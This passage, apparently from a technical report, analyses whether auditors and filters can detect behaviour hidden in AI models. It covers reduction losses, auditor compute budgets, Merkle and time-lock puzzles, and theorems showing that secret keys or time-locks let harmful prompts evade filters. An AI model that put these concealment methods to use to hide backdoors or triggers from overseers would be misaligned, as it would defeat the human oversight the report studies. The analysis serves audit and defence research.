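Most of the loss, 384 of the 504 bits, comes from covering attackers with advantages as small as 2^−128. For an attacker who nearly always succeeds, d1 and d2 are close to zero and the loss falls to 2^120. The same arithmetic would then guarantee 2^173 steps, which is plenty.

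The figure of 2^293 is generous because it counts the steps needed to find the shortest vector, while the lattice problem in Regev's theorem accepts vectors up to roughly n^1.5 times longer, a factor of about 2^15 here. For a factor of 2^k, the exponent of the best known attack is roughly n/k, up to unknown factors. If those factors were 1, the problem would take about 2^68 steps. Even the smaller loss of 2^120 exceeds that, so the theorem would guarantee no security.

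A larger n helps because the loss grows like a power of n, while the work the attacks require grows much faster. If the hider wants the proof to exclude every LWE attacker with fewer than 2^128 steps and an advantage of at least 2^−128, n must be about 2,260 on the generous estimate and about 14,000 on the n/k estimate. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the guarantee is achievable in principle, though not at n = 1024. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise think that larger parameters might make the theorem meaningful with a tolerable slowdown.

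Later work has not closed the gap. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) gives a reduction that doesn't need a quantum computer, but it only shows that LWE in dimension n is at least as hard as a lattice problem in dimension about √n. For n = 1024 that is dimension 32, where an ordinary computer finds shortest vectors almost at once. Aggarwal, Leong and Veliche (2024) call the earlier reductions, including this one, "lossy", and instead measure hardness by the best success probability that a polynomial-time algorithm can reach. Bakos Lang (2019) calculated the tightness gaps of three similar reductions for a related lattice problem called SIS. There seems to be no comparable estimate for the further reduction from LWE to CLWE, which would add its own loss.

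At practical sizes, the worst-case theorem therefore adds no bits of security to an audit claim. Any estimate in bits has to come from attacks on CLWE itself, at the dimension the hider uses.

### The dispute over loose proofs

Cryptographers have argued for two decades about how much this matters. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, summarise their long series of critiques in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019). One of their complaints is that a proof can be correct and still have a gap so large that its guarantee is meaningless at practical sizes. They would prefer the word "argument" to "proof", because outsiders take a proof to mean certainty.

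Their sharper criticism is that designers cite loose proofs and then choose sizes as if the proofs were tight. In 2017, Chatterjee and colleagues, including Koblitz and Menezes, wrote that they knew of no standardised or deployed protocol whose sizes had been properly enlarged to cover the gap. This is because the increase can be too large for anyone to seriously recommend. Complexity leveraging, a common proof technique for signatures, loses 256 bits, so restoring a 128-bit guarantee for a scheme based on factoring would mean increasing the modulus from 3,072 bits to about 40,000.

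In another of their examples, the gap is dangerous as well as inconvenient. A proof for NMAC, a close relative of the widely used tagging method HMAC, loses a factor equal to the message length times the number of queries, and another factor equal to the number of users. With messages of 2^25 blocks, 2^30 queries and 2^25 users, the total loss is 80 bits, which reduces 128 bits of security to 48. Krzysztof Pietrzak then found an attack showing that, in general, no proof can avoid the part of the loss that comes from message length and queries.

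The usual reply is that proofs are valuable even without good numbers. Chatterjee and colleagues quote an anonymous reviewer who wrote that loose proofs "still are powerful qualitative indicators of security". Regev's theorem offers some support for this. It requires the errors in LWE to be above a certain size. For six years this requirement might have looked like a technicality, but in 2011 Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge found a much faster attack that works when the errors are smaller. The requirement therefore reflected a real difference in hardness, even though the proof's concrete guarantee was empty.

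The critics, Koblitz and Menezes, give an example where looseness seems harmless. For an encryption scheme by Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin, the gap comes from certain requests that the attacker may make, and an informal argument suggests that the answers don't help the attacker. Koblitz and Menezes also accept that proofs rule out whole classes of attack and force authors to be precise. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, called them reactionary in an essay answering their first paper, but he was defending rigorous analysis in general, not loose bounds.

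The critics seem to be right about the numbers. Nobody in the dispute has shown how to get a 128-bit guarantee from a proof that loses more bits of security than the underlying problem provides. If the proof of an audit theorem loses 200 bits, the hider can't use it to claim that a 2^80-step audit is infeasible, but the bank can't conclude from the loss that such an audit would work. The best available evidence of feasibility is then how the known attacks perform on the construction itself.

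### Attacks that exist and that nobody can write down

The definition of (t, ε)-security is also flawed, because it covers every auditor with a running time of at most t, including algorithms that exist mathematically but that nobody could ever find. For example, a hash function compresses long messages into short strings. There are more messages than hashes, so some different messages must have the same hash. A very fast algorithm that prints two such messages therefore exists, since it only has to contain them, but for a good hash function nobody can write it down.

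An auditor cannot have the answer built in like this, because the test picks a new secret key each time. Some precomputed information can still help against most keys. In the MD5 attack on AES described above, the attacker can append a short string before hashing. The advantage varies with the string, and some strings happen to give a much larger advantage than average. An algorithm with one of the best strings built in runs just as fast as one without it, but finding that string may take far more work than guessing the key.

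Bernstein and Lange use more powerful precomputation of this kind to show that, under standard heuristics, there are attacks that succeed with high probability in considerably fewer than 2^128 steps against AES-128, the NIST P-256 elliptic curve, DSA-3072 and RSA-3072, all of which are supposed to have 128 bits of security. Asymptotically, the precomputation divides the exponent by 1.5 for elliptic curves but only by 1.16 for RSA. If the factor of 1.5 held exactly at the size of P-256, its 128 bits would become about 85.

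Bernstein and Lange stress that users needn't worry about these attacks, because finding and then running them would take much more computation than an ordinary 2^128-step attack. The standard definition counts the work of running an attack but not of finding it. Bellare and colleagues' 1997 paper had already added the length of the attacker's program to t, so storing a table of 2^80 entries in the program increases t, but the computation needed to produce those entries still isn't counted.

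The mistake has affected published numbers. In 2006 Mihir Bellare gave a proof for NMAC that was valid only if its assumption covered attackers with advice of this sort. Bellare then took key guessing as the best attack and concluded that NMAC with MD5 was secure up to about 2^44 queries for messages of up to 2^20 blocks. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that attacks with such advice do much better than guessing. Accounting for those attacks lowers the guarantee to at most 2^22 queries.

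Bernstein and Lange consider several repairs and recommend two. The first measures an attack by the chip area it needs multiplied by its running time, so large tables increase the result. The second requires that the attack be constructible, so that the work of finding it counts. They advise against returning to the uniform algorithms of asymptotic theory, which work for every n.

It is simplest for an audit theorem to state whether t includes precomputation. If each model has its own independently chosen problem, an auditor has to repeat the precomputation for every model, so t should include it. If a hider uses the same public parameters in thousands of models, an auditor could do one very large calculation and reuse the result for all of them. The average computation per model might then be closer to the lower figure.

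### A template for restating an audit theorem

Suppose that problem P at size n has b bits of security against the best known attack, and that the reduction loses L bits. The concrete form of an audit theorem is then:

*Unless someone finds a better attack on P at size n, an auditor with t steps and q queries succeeds with probability at most ε = t · 2^(L − b).*

For a yes-or-no test, the bound on the advantage is the square root of this figure, with b and L both measured by t/ε². If the result is 1 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing against that auditor. If L depends on ε or q, as it does in a proof that squares the success probability, its value must be calculated for the specific auditor.

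The last column below fills in the template for the black-box theorem, assuming the hider used HAWK-512 signatures and the auditor is looking for an input on which the two models differ.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The exact task the auditor would have to solve | Forging a HAWK-512 signature |
| Size | The value of n in this model, not a range | 512 |
| Best known attack | Steps, date, type of computer, and whether precomputation counts | About 2^108 operations, by Anthropic's 2026 estimate |
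| Reduction loss | L, for the auditor in question | Close to 0, because finding the input amounts to a forgery |
| Auditor | t, q and the resulting ε | t = 2^80 including the work of answering queries, so ε is about 2^−28 |

A white-box claim based on CLWE needs the same five entries. The number of steps in the attack must be for CLWE at the model's dimension, and someone has to extract L from the proof, including any component-by-component replacement. Without both entries, the formula gives no value of ε for the bank's model.

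## How much computation an auditor could bring

The template also needs a value for t, the number of steps the auditor can run. The HAWK-512 example used 2^80, about as many keys as the world's largest AI data centre could try in a year if it did nothing else.

### Budgets as powers of two

Ten is about 2^3.32, so multiplying the exponent of a power of ten by 3.32 gives the exponent of the equivalent power of two. A very large training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations is therefore roughly 2^90 operations.

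Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data centre. Its chips have the combined capacity of 1.475 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. One H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The whole site can therefore perform about 2.9 × 10^21 operations a second, or 9.2 × 10^28 (2^96.2) a year. At that speed, the 10^27-operation training run would take about four days.

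Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers worldwide had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. It also estimates, in *Data Insights*, that total capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If that rate held through 2026, the world's AI chips are now equivalent to about 52 million H100s, which could perform 3.2 × 10^30 operations, or 2^101.4, in a year.

Bitcoin miners compute hashes, which is closer to what a codebreaker does. Together they compute around 10^21 hashes a second, a rate they first reached in 2025. That is about 3.2 × 10^28 hashes a year, or 2^94.7.

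These inputs are rough. The H100 unit measures theoretical peak speed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range of about a factor of two, which is one bit. Epoch AI expects the power figures in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which is half a bit. Neither uncertainty matters much against a gap of 28 bits.

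### From chip operations to key trials

The difference in units requires a much larger correction. An operation on an AI chip is one addition or multiplication of two small numbers, while trying a key means running a whole cipher.

Testing one AES-128 key takes about 29,000 (2^15) single-bit logical operations. Most of them go into the cipher's 200 substitution steps, which need about 115 each. A chip's 32-bit integer units can process 32 keys in parallel, so each key takes about 900 instructions. An H100 can execute roughly 1.6 × 10^13 such instructions a second, so it can try about 1.8 × 10^10 keys a second. It can perform 110,000 times as many 8-bit operations in the same time, so an auditor's compute budget is about 17 bits smaller when counted in key trials than when counted in 8-bit operations.

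About 10 of those bits are lost because running AES once takes roughly 1,000 instructions. The other 7 are lost because most of an H100's arithmetic comes from circuits that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers. Those circuits are almost no help with AES, which combines and rearranges exact bits. The standard hash function SHA-256 needs around 2,500 instructions, so the loss for hashes is about 18 bits.

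| Budget | Chip operations | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^27 operations | 2^89.7 | about 2^73 AES keys |
| Colossus 2 for a year | 2^96.2 | about 2^79 AES keys |
| All AI chips for a year | 2^101.4 | about 2^84 AES keys |
| Bitcoin network for a year | not applicable | 2^94.7 hashes |

Bernstein (2015) notes that finding an AES-128 key by brute force takes 2^127 trials on average, each requiring slightly less computation than a normal use of the cipher. All the AI chips in the world would need several trillion years to find the key this way.

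Bitcoin's machines do so well in the table because they are designed to compute a single function. Each Bitcoin hash applies SHA-256 twice, and the world's AI chips could compute only about 2^82 of these hashes in a year, some 6,000 times fewer than the miners do. A mining machine computes about 2^14 times as many hashes per joule as an H100. An auditor who could afford to design chips for one attack would recover most of what is lost in the conversion. A careful hider should therefore assume that a very well-funded auditor could run about 2^95 trials a year, rather than 2^84.

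The 17-bit discount also does not apply to some attacks. Sieving, the fastest known way to find short vectors in a lattice, spends most of its time multiplying long lists of vectors together, which is close to what AI chips are designed to do. In 2021 Léo Ducas, Marc Stevens and Wessel van Woerden used the matrix circuits of four graphics chips to solve a 180-dimensional lattice challenge in about 52 days. LWE and CLWE are lattice problems in this sense, so it is safer to compare audit claims that rest on them with the middle column of the table, provided the attack estimate also counts chip operations.

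### Memory, and steps that must wait for each other

Key guessing is unusual among attacks because it needs almost no memory and any number of machines can share the work without communicating.

An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its own memory, and it can perform nearly 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. An attack that needs a fresh byte for every operation would therefore lose 9 bits, and more if the data were on another chip. The lists that sieving stores also grow with the lattice's dimension. Under the usual heuristics, each extra dimension multiplies the time by 2^0.292 and the memory by 2^0.208, so an auditor who obtains a million times more operations needs about 19,000 times more memory to use them all. Other methods need little memory but take more steps.

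Some computations cannot be divided among processors. In 1999 Ronald Rivest set a puzzle that required about 2^46 squarings, each starting from the result of the one before. He expected it to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after three and a half years on one ordinary processor, and a data centre full of such processors would not have finished any sooner. A chip that runs at two billion cycles a second can complete a chain of at most about 2^56 dependent steps in a year, however many other chips the auditor owns.

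### How many bits a year

A budget that grows by a factor g each year gains log2(g) bits a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 1.3 bits a year. If the auditor's budget grew at this rate, the 28-bit gap between it and the attack in the HAWK-512 example would close in about 21 years.

The same gap closes at quite different dates under other growth rates that Epoch AI has measured.

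| What grows | Factor per year | Bits per year | Years to gain 28 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold per quarter, 2023 | about 6 | 2.6 | 11 |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | about 3.3 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Capacity sold per quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Performance per dollar | about 1.5 | 0.6 | 49 |

The figure for single data centres comes from Epoch AI's finding that the record has doubled every seven months. This growth is uneven, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) shows the site quadrupling between January and June 2026, a gain of two bits in five months. The last row assumes that the auditor's spending stays flat and only the chips improve. Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% a year for growth in that case, so 28 bits would take 38 to 63 years.

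Twenty-one years of growth at the current rate would increase computing power 270-million-fold, and it is hard to see where the electricity would come from. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth of the leading machines about equally to more chips and faster chips, each up 1.6-fold a year, and finds that the machines' power needs doubled annually. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks can already draw 20.4 gigawatts. If that total doubled every year, it would exceed the world's present electricity output in seven or eight years. If growth in computing power slowed to the rate at which performance per dollar improves, the 28 bits would last about 40 years.

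Growth could also speed up for a while. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report a projection in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that there will be ten times as many AI chips by the end of 2028, an increase of 3.3 bits in a little over two years. A return to the pace of 2023 would cut the 21 years to 11.

Not all of this growth helps with cryptanalysis. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) attributes the difference to the memory, the links between chips and the low-precision formats of Nvidia's newest products. Better memory would speed up sieving, but a lower-precision format would not speed up an attack on AES.

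Working on the same problem for years also adds little. If an auditor's computing budget grows 2.5-fold annually, all its work to date is only about 1.7 times the work it did in the latest year, a gain of less than one bit. Better algorithms can make an attack feasible much sooner than growth in computing power can. Anthropic's attack took 42 bits off HAWK-512 at once, as much as 32 years of growth at the current rate.

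### Energy as a ceiling

Ordinary computation requires a minimum amount of energy. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

At the Landauer limit, a counter that erased one bit per step would need about 10^18 joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, to reach 2^128. The world generates that much electricity in roughly three days, so the limit alone does not put 2^128 steps out of reach, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. But testing one AES key takes about 2^15 bit operations. If each operation erases a bit, trying all 2^128 keys would take about 300 years of the world's electricity, and one year's electricity would be enough for at most 2^120 trials.

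A good Bitcoin miner today uses about 15 joules per trillion hashes, roughly 2^14 times the Landauer minimum for the same circuit. Conventional hardware can therefore gain at most 14 more bits of efficiency. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy than this minimum, but nobody has built one that could run a cipher at a useful scale.

Counting to 2^256 at room temperature would take 3.3 × 10^56 joules, the energy released by converting nearly two billion suns entirely into heat. Running the counter at the temperature of empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, would reduce this to about 17 million suns.

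In *Universal security*, Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé built a more familiar scale from measured energy use. Factoring a 768-bit number took about half a million kilowatt-hours, enough to bring two Olympic swimming pools to the boil. They rated that effort at 66 bits, so boiling one pool corresponds to 65 bits. Boiling Lake Geneva corresponds to 90 bits, boiling all the water on Earth to 114, a year of the Sun's total output to 140, and the mass-energy of the observable universe to 256.

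The scale depends on the hardware available when it was made. Half a million kilowatt-hours for 2^66 steps is about 24 billionths of a joule per step. A current mining machine computes a Bitcoin hash with about 1,600 times less energy, which moves every level up by almost 11 bits. The energy needed to boil all the water on Earth would now be enough for about 2^125 hashes. In *Universal security measures for crypto primitives*, Leichter (2013) responded to the paper by estimating from physical limits that at most about 2^315 bit flips are possible. That would be too few to count through the keys of a 320-bit cipher, even at one flip per key.

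### Quantum search

A quantum computer could search with far fewer steps. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, finds one marked item among N possibilities in about 0.785·√N rounds, where an ordinary search needs N/2 trials on average. For AES-128 that is 2^63.7 rounds instead of 2^127 trials, which seems to halve the effective key length.

A single machine has to complete all 1.4 × 10^19 rounds in order, because each round takes the quantum state left by the previous one and slightly increases the probability of the right key. At a million rounds a second, which is very optimistic for a machine that must correct its own errors throughout, this would take about 460,000 years.

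If M machines divide the keys among themselves, each has N/M keys to search, but the search time falls only by a factor of √M. Cutting the time from 460,000 years to one would therefore take 460,000², or about 210 billion, quantum computers. Together they would perform 2^82.5 rounds, losing much of the computation that quantum search saves. Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that no quantum search can divide the work more efficiently.

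NIST's security levels take this into account. In its 2022 call for new signature schemes, NIST estimates that an AES-128 key search takes 2^143 gates on a classical computer. On a quantum computer, it takes 2^157 gates divided by the number of gates the machine can run in sequence. NIST suggests that a machine could plausibly run 2^40 gates in sequence in a year, which puts the search at 2^117 gates. The quantum computer's advantage is then 26 bits, rather than the 64 bits that a full square-root speedup would give. Each quantum gate will also require far more resources than a classical one because of error correction.

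Grover's algorithm also has to evaluate the model on many inputs in superposition. An auditor with the model's weights could in principle build the model as a quantum circuit and search for an input with a stated property, such as an approved loan application that would be rejected after a tiny change. If the bank can reach the model only through Snoogle's website, its queries are classical and it can't get the square-root speedup.

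All this concerns search without structure to exploit, and a quantum computer may do far better where there is structure. Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in polynomial time, so a hider who used them for the black-box construction would have no lasting protection against a quantum auditor. The known improvement for general lattices is small. Quantum sieving lowers the exponent from 0.292 to about 0.257 per dimension, which in theory turns a 128-bit problem into a 113-bit one. It also needs an enormous memory that a quantum computer can read in superposition.

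### What a larger budget buys

Suppose an auditor's budget grows from 2^80 to 2^100 steps, a million-fold increase that would take 15 years at the current rate. The table shows how much larger a problem the auditor could then solve with each of the three imaginary attacks from earlier. It also includes plain key guessing and a cubic attack for comparison.

| Steps in the attack | Largest n with 2^80 steps | Largest n with 2^100 steps | Increase in n |
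|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 80 | 100 | 20 bits of key |
| 2^(n/100) | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| n^(log2 n) | about 490 | 1,024 | about 2-fold |
| n^10 | 256 | 1,024 | 4-fold |
| n^3 | about 110 million | about 11 billion | about 100-fold |

With a million times more computation, an auditor who is guessing keys can search for a key about 20 bits longer. A hider who switches from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key adds 128 bits. Even if the auditor took over every AI chip on Earth, the hider could cancel the gain by adding a few characters to the key. Claims that an auditor with "enormous compute" would see through the hiding are therefore wrong in this case, unless the auditor also has a better attack than guessing.

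With the cubic attack, by contrast, the auditor's extra computation covers problems a hundred times larger, so the auditor can expose a previously safe model whose n lies in that range without a better attack. The gain is smaller with n^10, but it still matters if the hider chose n with only a small margin. How much computation the auditor has is therefore one of the main facts to establish for an audit claim that rests on a polynomial gap, because a claim that was sound against the bank's own computers may fail against a government's.

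## The cost of hiding compared with the cost of finding

A hider that develops a leading AI model probably has more computing power than most of its auditors, so a claim that rests on a polynomial gap depends on both sides' computing budgets. The compute ratio, R, is the auditor's budget divided by the hider's.

Let H be the number of steps the hider uses to hide something, F the number the auditor needs to find it, and R the auditor's computing budget, in steps, divided by H. The auditor succeeds when R is at least F/H, called the winning ratio here. An auditor with as much computation as the whole developer usually has an R above 1, because hiding takes only part of the developer's budget. If hiding takes 1% of that budget, R is 100.

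### How the winning ratio grows

Suppose that finding takes c times as much computation as hiding, so F = cH. The winning ratio is then c, however much computation the hider uses. In Kaneko's result about hiders who control only the training labels, for example, the auditor reruns the training, which takes about as much computation as the hider's training run, so c is close to 1.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with a larger c. The auditor must decide whether a particular input triggers a hidden change in a model's behaviour. If an efficient algorithm can learn models of this kind from examples, the auditor can run it on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then check whether the relearned model gives the same answer as the suspect model on the particular input. One relearned model may be wrong, so the auditor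 repeats the procedure and takes a majority vote. The proof uses 200·ln(1/δ) repetitions for an error probability of at most δ, or about 920 for δ = 1%. If each repetition takes as much computation as the hider's training, the winning ratio is roughly 1,000. The method requires that the hidden change affect only a small fraction of inputs, and neural networks in general are probably not learnable in this sense. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a check that takes only about as long as running the tree once.

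With a quadratic gap, F = H², so the winning ratio F/H is H. The auditor must take 2^80 steps if the hider takes 2^40, and 2^120 if the hider takes 2^60. If the steps are hashes, one H100 chip could do the hider's 2^40 in about three minutes, and a thousand of them could do 2^60 in about two days. The Bitcoin network would need 20 minutes for 2^80 hashes and 42 million years for 2^120.

If the auditor has to guess a key, the work required grows exponentially with the key's length, while the hider needs very little computation to use the key. Encrypting a block with AES-128 takes about 2^15 bit operations. AES-256 takes about 1.4 times as many, or 2^15.5, because it repeats its scrambling 14 times instead of 10. The ratio of the auditor's work to the hider's is roughly the number of possible keys.

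| Cost of finding | Hider spends | Auditor must spend | Winning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000·H | 2^40 | 2^50 | 2^10 |
| 1,000·H | 2^60 | 2^70 | 2^10 |
| H² | 2^40 | 2^80 | 2^40 |
| H² | 2^60 | 2^120 | 2^60 |
| Guessing a 128-bit key | 2^15 | 2^143 | 2^128 |
| Guessing a 256-bit key | 2^15.5 | about 2^272 | 2^256 |

If a developer uses 10^27 operations (about 2^90) for training and another 1% of that for hiding, an auditor with 10^27 operations has an R of 100. If finding takes 1,000 times as many operations as hiding, this auditor falls short by a factor of ten, which a few more years of hardware growth or a larger grant would make up. If finding takes the square of the number of operations used for hiding, the auditor falls short by a factor of about 2^76. An auditor with the developer's resources therefore can't overcome a quadratic gap, even though a theorist would call such an audit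 efficient.

### Merkle's puzzles

The standard example of a quadratic gap comes from one of the first attempts at public-key cryptography. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, proposed a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent each other.

In the version that Merkle published in 1978, Alice sends Bob n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve and contains a different secret. Bob picks one at random, solves it, and sends Alice a hash of the secret so that she knows which one he has. Alice and Bob each take about n steps. Eve, the eavesdropper, does not know which puzzle Bob picked, so she has to solve half of them on average, which takes about n²/2 steps.

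Eve is like an auditor who can read every message between a model and its users, but not the secrets that either side holds. *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) proves that a cleverer scheme could not increase her disadvantage, at least in an idealised setting where the only tool is a random oracle, a perfectly random function that everyone can query but nobody can analyse. The proof counts only queries and places no limit on Eve's other computation. If Alice and Bob make at most n queries each and end up with the same key with probability ρ, then for any δ below ρ, Eve can find the key with probability at least ρ − δ using on the order of n²/δ² queries.

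The best attack known before then, by Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich, took about n^6 queries, so a scheme that took 10^9 operations to run might still have taken 10^54 to break. Barak and Mahmoody say such a scheme could have been good enough for many applications. Their own attack needs on the order of 10^18 queries, and the Bitcoin network computes that many hashes in a millisecond.

The limit applies only to people who start without a shared secret. If Alice and Bob already share a k-bit key, they can use it with a few queries to the same random function, while Eve may have to try all 2^k keys. An auditor who wants to know how much more work finding takes than hiding should therefore ask whether the hider had an earlier chance to give someone a key. Snoogle would have many such chances because it sells its service privately to loan applicants.

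Merkle also argued that a polynomial gap becomes more useful as computers improve. If everyone's computers become 1,000 times faster, Alice and Bob can make n 1,000 times larger without waiting any longer. The work Eve must do then grows a million-fold, but her computing power grows only a thousand-fold. An auditor who always has a million times the hider's compute succeeds only while H is below about 2^20. Faster computers help the hider only until delivery, when H becomes fixed. At a growth rate of 1.3 bits a year, an auditor's compute would rise from 2^80 steps to 2^120 in about 31 years.

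The quadratic figure calls for caution because real hash functions are not random oracles, and because proofs that avoid this idealisation give a smaller gap. Biham, Goren and Ishai assumed a one-way function that is very hard to invert and obtained a gap of n^(2−10δ), where δ measures how far the function falls short of a certain ideal hardness. With δ = 0.05 the exponent is 1.5, so if the hider takes 2^60 steps, the auditor must take 2^90 instead of 2^120.

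The other reason is quantum search, which finds Merkle's key in about n queries and so removes the gap in query counts. In practice the speedup is smaller, as with quantum key search. For n = 2^60, a single quantum computer running a million rounds a second would take about 36,000 years. Later work by Brassard and colleagues restored part of the gap with a scheme that Alice and Bob can run on ordinary computers but that requires nearly n^1.5 queries from a quantum eavesdropper.

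Nobody uses Merkle's puzzles today, because later schemes have, as far as anyone knows, superpolynomial gaps. Those schemes depend on algebraic problems such as factoring, which may have undiscovered weaknesses. Barak and Mahmoody suggest that if the algebraic schemes were broken, people might turn to schemes like Merkle's. A hider could do the same, and the ratio of the auditor's compute to the hider's would then matter a great deal.

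### Time-lock puzzles

In other constructions the intended recipient has to do nearly as much work as the auditor. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a chosen number of steps, T, to open. In the best-known design, by Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), the solver squares a number T times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N each time. N is the product of two primes known to the creator, who can use them to take a shortcut to the answer. Everyone else apparently has to do the squarings in order. Rivest's 35-year puzzle was of this type, with an N of 2,048 bits, so the shortcut takes roughly 2,000 squarings instead of 2^46.

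Under the formal definition, no polynomial-size attacker can open the puzzle if its longest chain of dependent steps is at most T^α, for some fixed α below 1. Because only the length of the chain matters, the two sides should be compared by how fast they can perform sequential steps, and total computing budgets can be misleading. Bernard Fabrot averaged roughly 700,000 squarings a second when he solved the Rivest puzzle. At that speed, a program with ten seconds to run can open a puzzle that a program limited to one second cannot, even if the second program has a thousand times as many chips.

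A random oracle alone is not enough to build time-lock puzzles. Barak and Mahmoody report that Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan ruled out any design in that setting that forces the solver to take more parallel time than the creator. These puzzles therefore need problems with more structure, which can provide shortcuts. For example, a large quantum computer could factor N with Shor's algorithm and open the squaring puzzle at once. Newer designs use a version of LWE, which may resist quantum computers.

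### What the filtering theorems cover

A filter is a program that screens a language model's prompts or answers. In this report's terms, it is a black-box auditor that examines one prompt or answer at a time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), proves several limits on such filters. Filter builders may query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it is in use.

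The theorems differ in their assumptions and in the filters they exclude. In the table, n is the security parameter and α is again a fixed number between 0 and 1.

| Theorem | Assumption | Filters covered | Other conditions | Holds if the filter has the model's compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, main result | The squaring time-lock puzzle is secure | Those that take far fewer than T^α steps, where T is roughly the model's own time per token | None; any user can write the harmful prompts | No |
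| Prompts, secret key | One-way functions exist | Every polynomial-time filter | The model and the prompt's author share a secret key | Yes |
| Prompts, public key | Public-key encryption exists | Every polynomial-time filter, even one that knows the public key | The author uses a public key that belongs to the model | Yes |
| Answers | The squaring time-lock puzzle is secure | Those that take up to 2^(αn) steps, although the model's time is only polynomial in n | Judging the harm may take longer than the filter has | Yes, within that limit |

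Each theorem proves that filtering fails for at least one model, so it does not automatically apply to models already in use. Each also requires the filter to let innocent prompts or answers through. Another theorem covers filters that can rewrite prompts as well as reject them, and assumes a watermark that can survive the rewriting.

The main theorem requires the fewest conditions on the people involved, but its obstacle is the easiest for an auditor to overcome. To tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, a filter would have to open a time-lock puzzle early. The model must also open the puzzle, without a secret that would make this easier. If a filter can perform T steps as quickly as the model, it can do whatever the model does, so the winning ratio is about 1.

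The theorem may not even exclude every filter that uses fewer steps than the model. It guarantees that a suitable α exists but doesn't give its value. If T is 2^40 and α is 0.9, the theorem excludes filters with fewer than about 2^36 steps. If α is 0.5, it excludes only those with fewer than about 2^20 steps, about a millionth of the number the model uses. Most cryptographers believe that squaring has no substantial shortcut, which would put α close to 1, but the theorem does not prove this.

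The main theorem's bound on the filter's advantage is also weaker than usual. In the other three theorems the advantage is negligible, but here it is only smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. If that power were one half, a filter could have an advantage of about 2% at n = 2,048. That would help little in judging a single prompt, but an auditor who collected a few thousand prompts from the same source might learn whether the source was honest.

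The two theorems about keys hold against much stronger filters. The model's extra work is only polynomial in the key length, while a filter that had to guess a 128-bit secret key would need a compute ratio close to 2^128. When the model and the author already share a secret, one-way functions are enough. When they have only a public key, the theorem assumes public-key encryption. This difference fits Impagliazzo and Rudich's result that no standard black-box proof can build secure key agreement from one-way functions alone, since public-key encryption provides key agreement. If the secret has to conceal only one harmful prompt, Ball and colleagues need no hardness assumption.

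These results apply only if someone built the model to cooperate with the people who misuse it. They also concern auditors who don't inspect the model's internals. The key is somewhere inside the model, where a white-box auditor can search for it but a filter has no access. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to weights and other internals.

### Filters that are slower than the model

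The theorem about answers is stronger than the main theorem in one respect, because it covers filters that use more computation than the model. Its weak point is its definition of harm. A "harmfulness measure", which represents the outside world, determines which answers are harmful. Neither the model nor the filter can access this measure while the model is running, and computing it may take far longer than running either of them. The theorem shows that for some model and some such measure, the filter cannot recognise the harmful answers.

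The proof does not show that any familiar kind of harm is difficult to recognise, because it uses a measure of harm chosen to suit the model. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Their example of a harder case is a long business plan that would cut costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

Here the auditor's computation should be compared with that of whoever uses the answer, and the developer's budget hardly matters. Suppose the harm appears only after someone has done a week of sequential computation on an answer. A filter that must release each answer within a second can't detect it, but an auditor who can hold the answer for a week can do the same computation before releasing it. Ball and colleagues note that with a shorter puzzle, measuring harm would take less computation, but the theorem would cover only faster filters. The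 auditor therefore needs more time when the harm takes longer to appear, and less when it appears sooner.

### Why assume a weaker filter?

The main theorem depends on the filter having less computing power than the model. The researchers who proved it defended this assumption in 2025, arguing that anyone with the resources for an equally powerful filter might as well train a new model to replace the untrusted one, and that such a filter would itself need to be aligned.

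The 2026 version relies more on current practice. Most filters are small language models, since a large one would add delay and cost. Meta's largest Llama Guard filter has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than models such as GPT-5 or Gemini. Ball and colleagues think this reflects how much more developers spend on capability than on safety.

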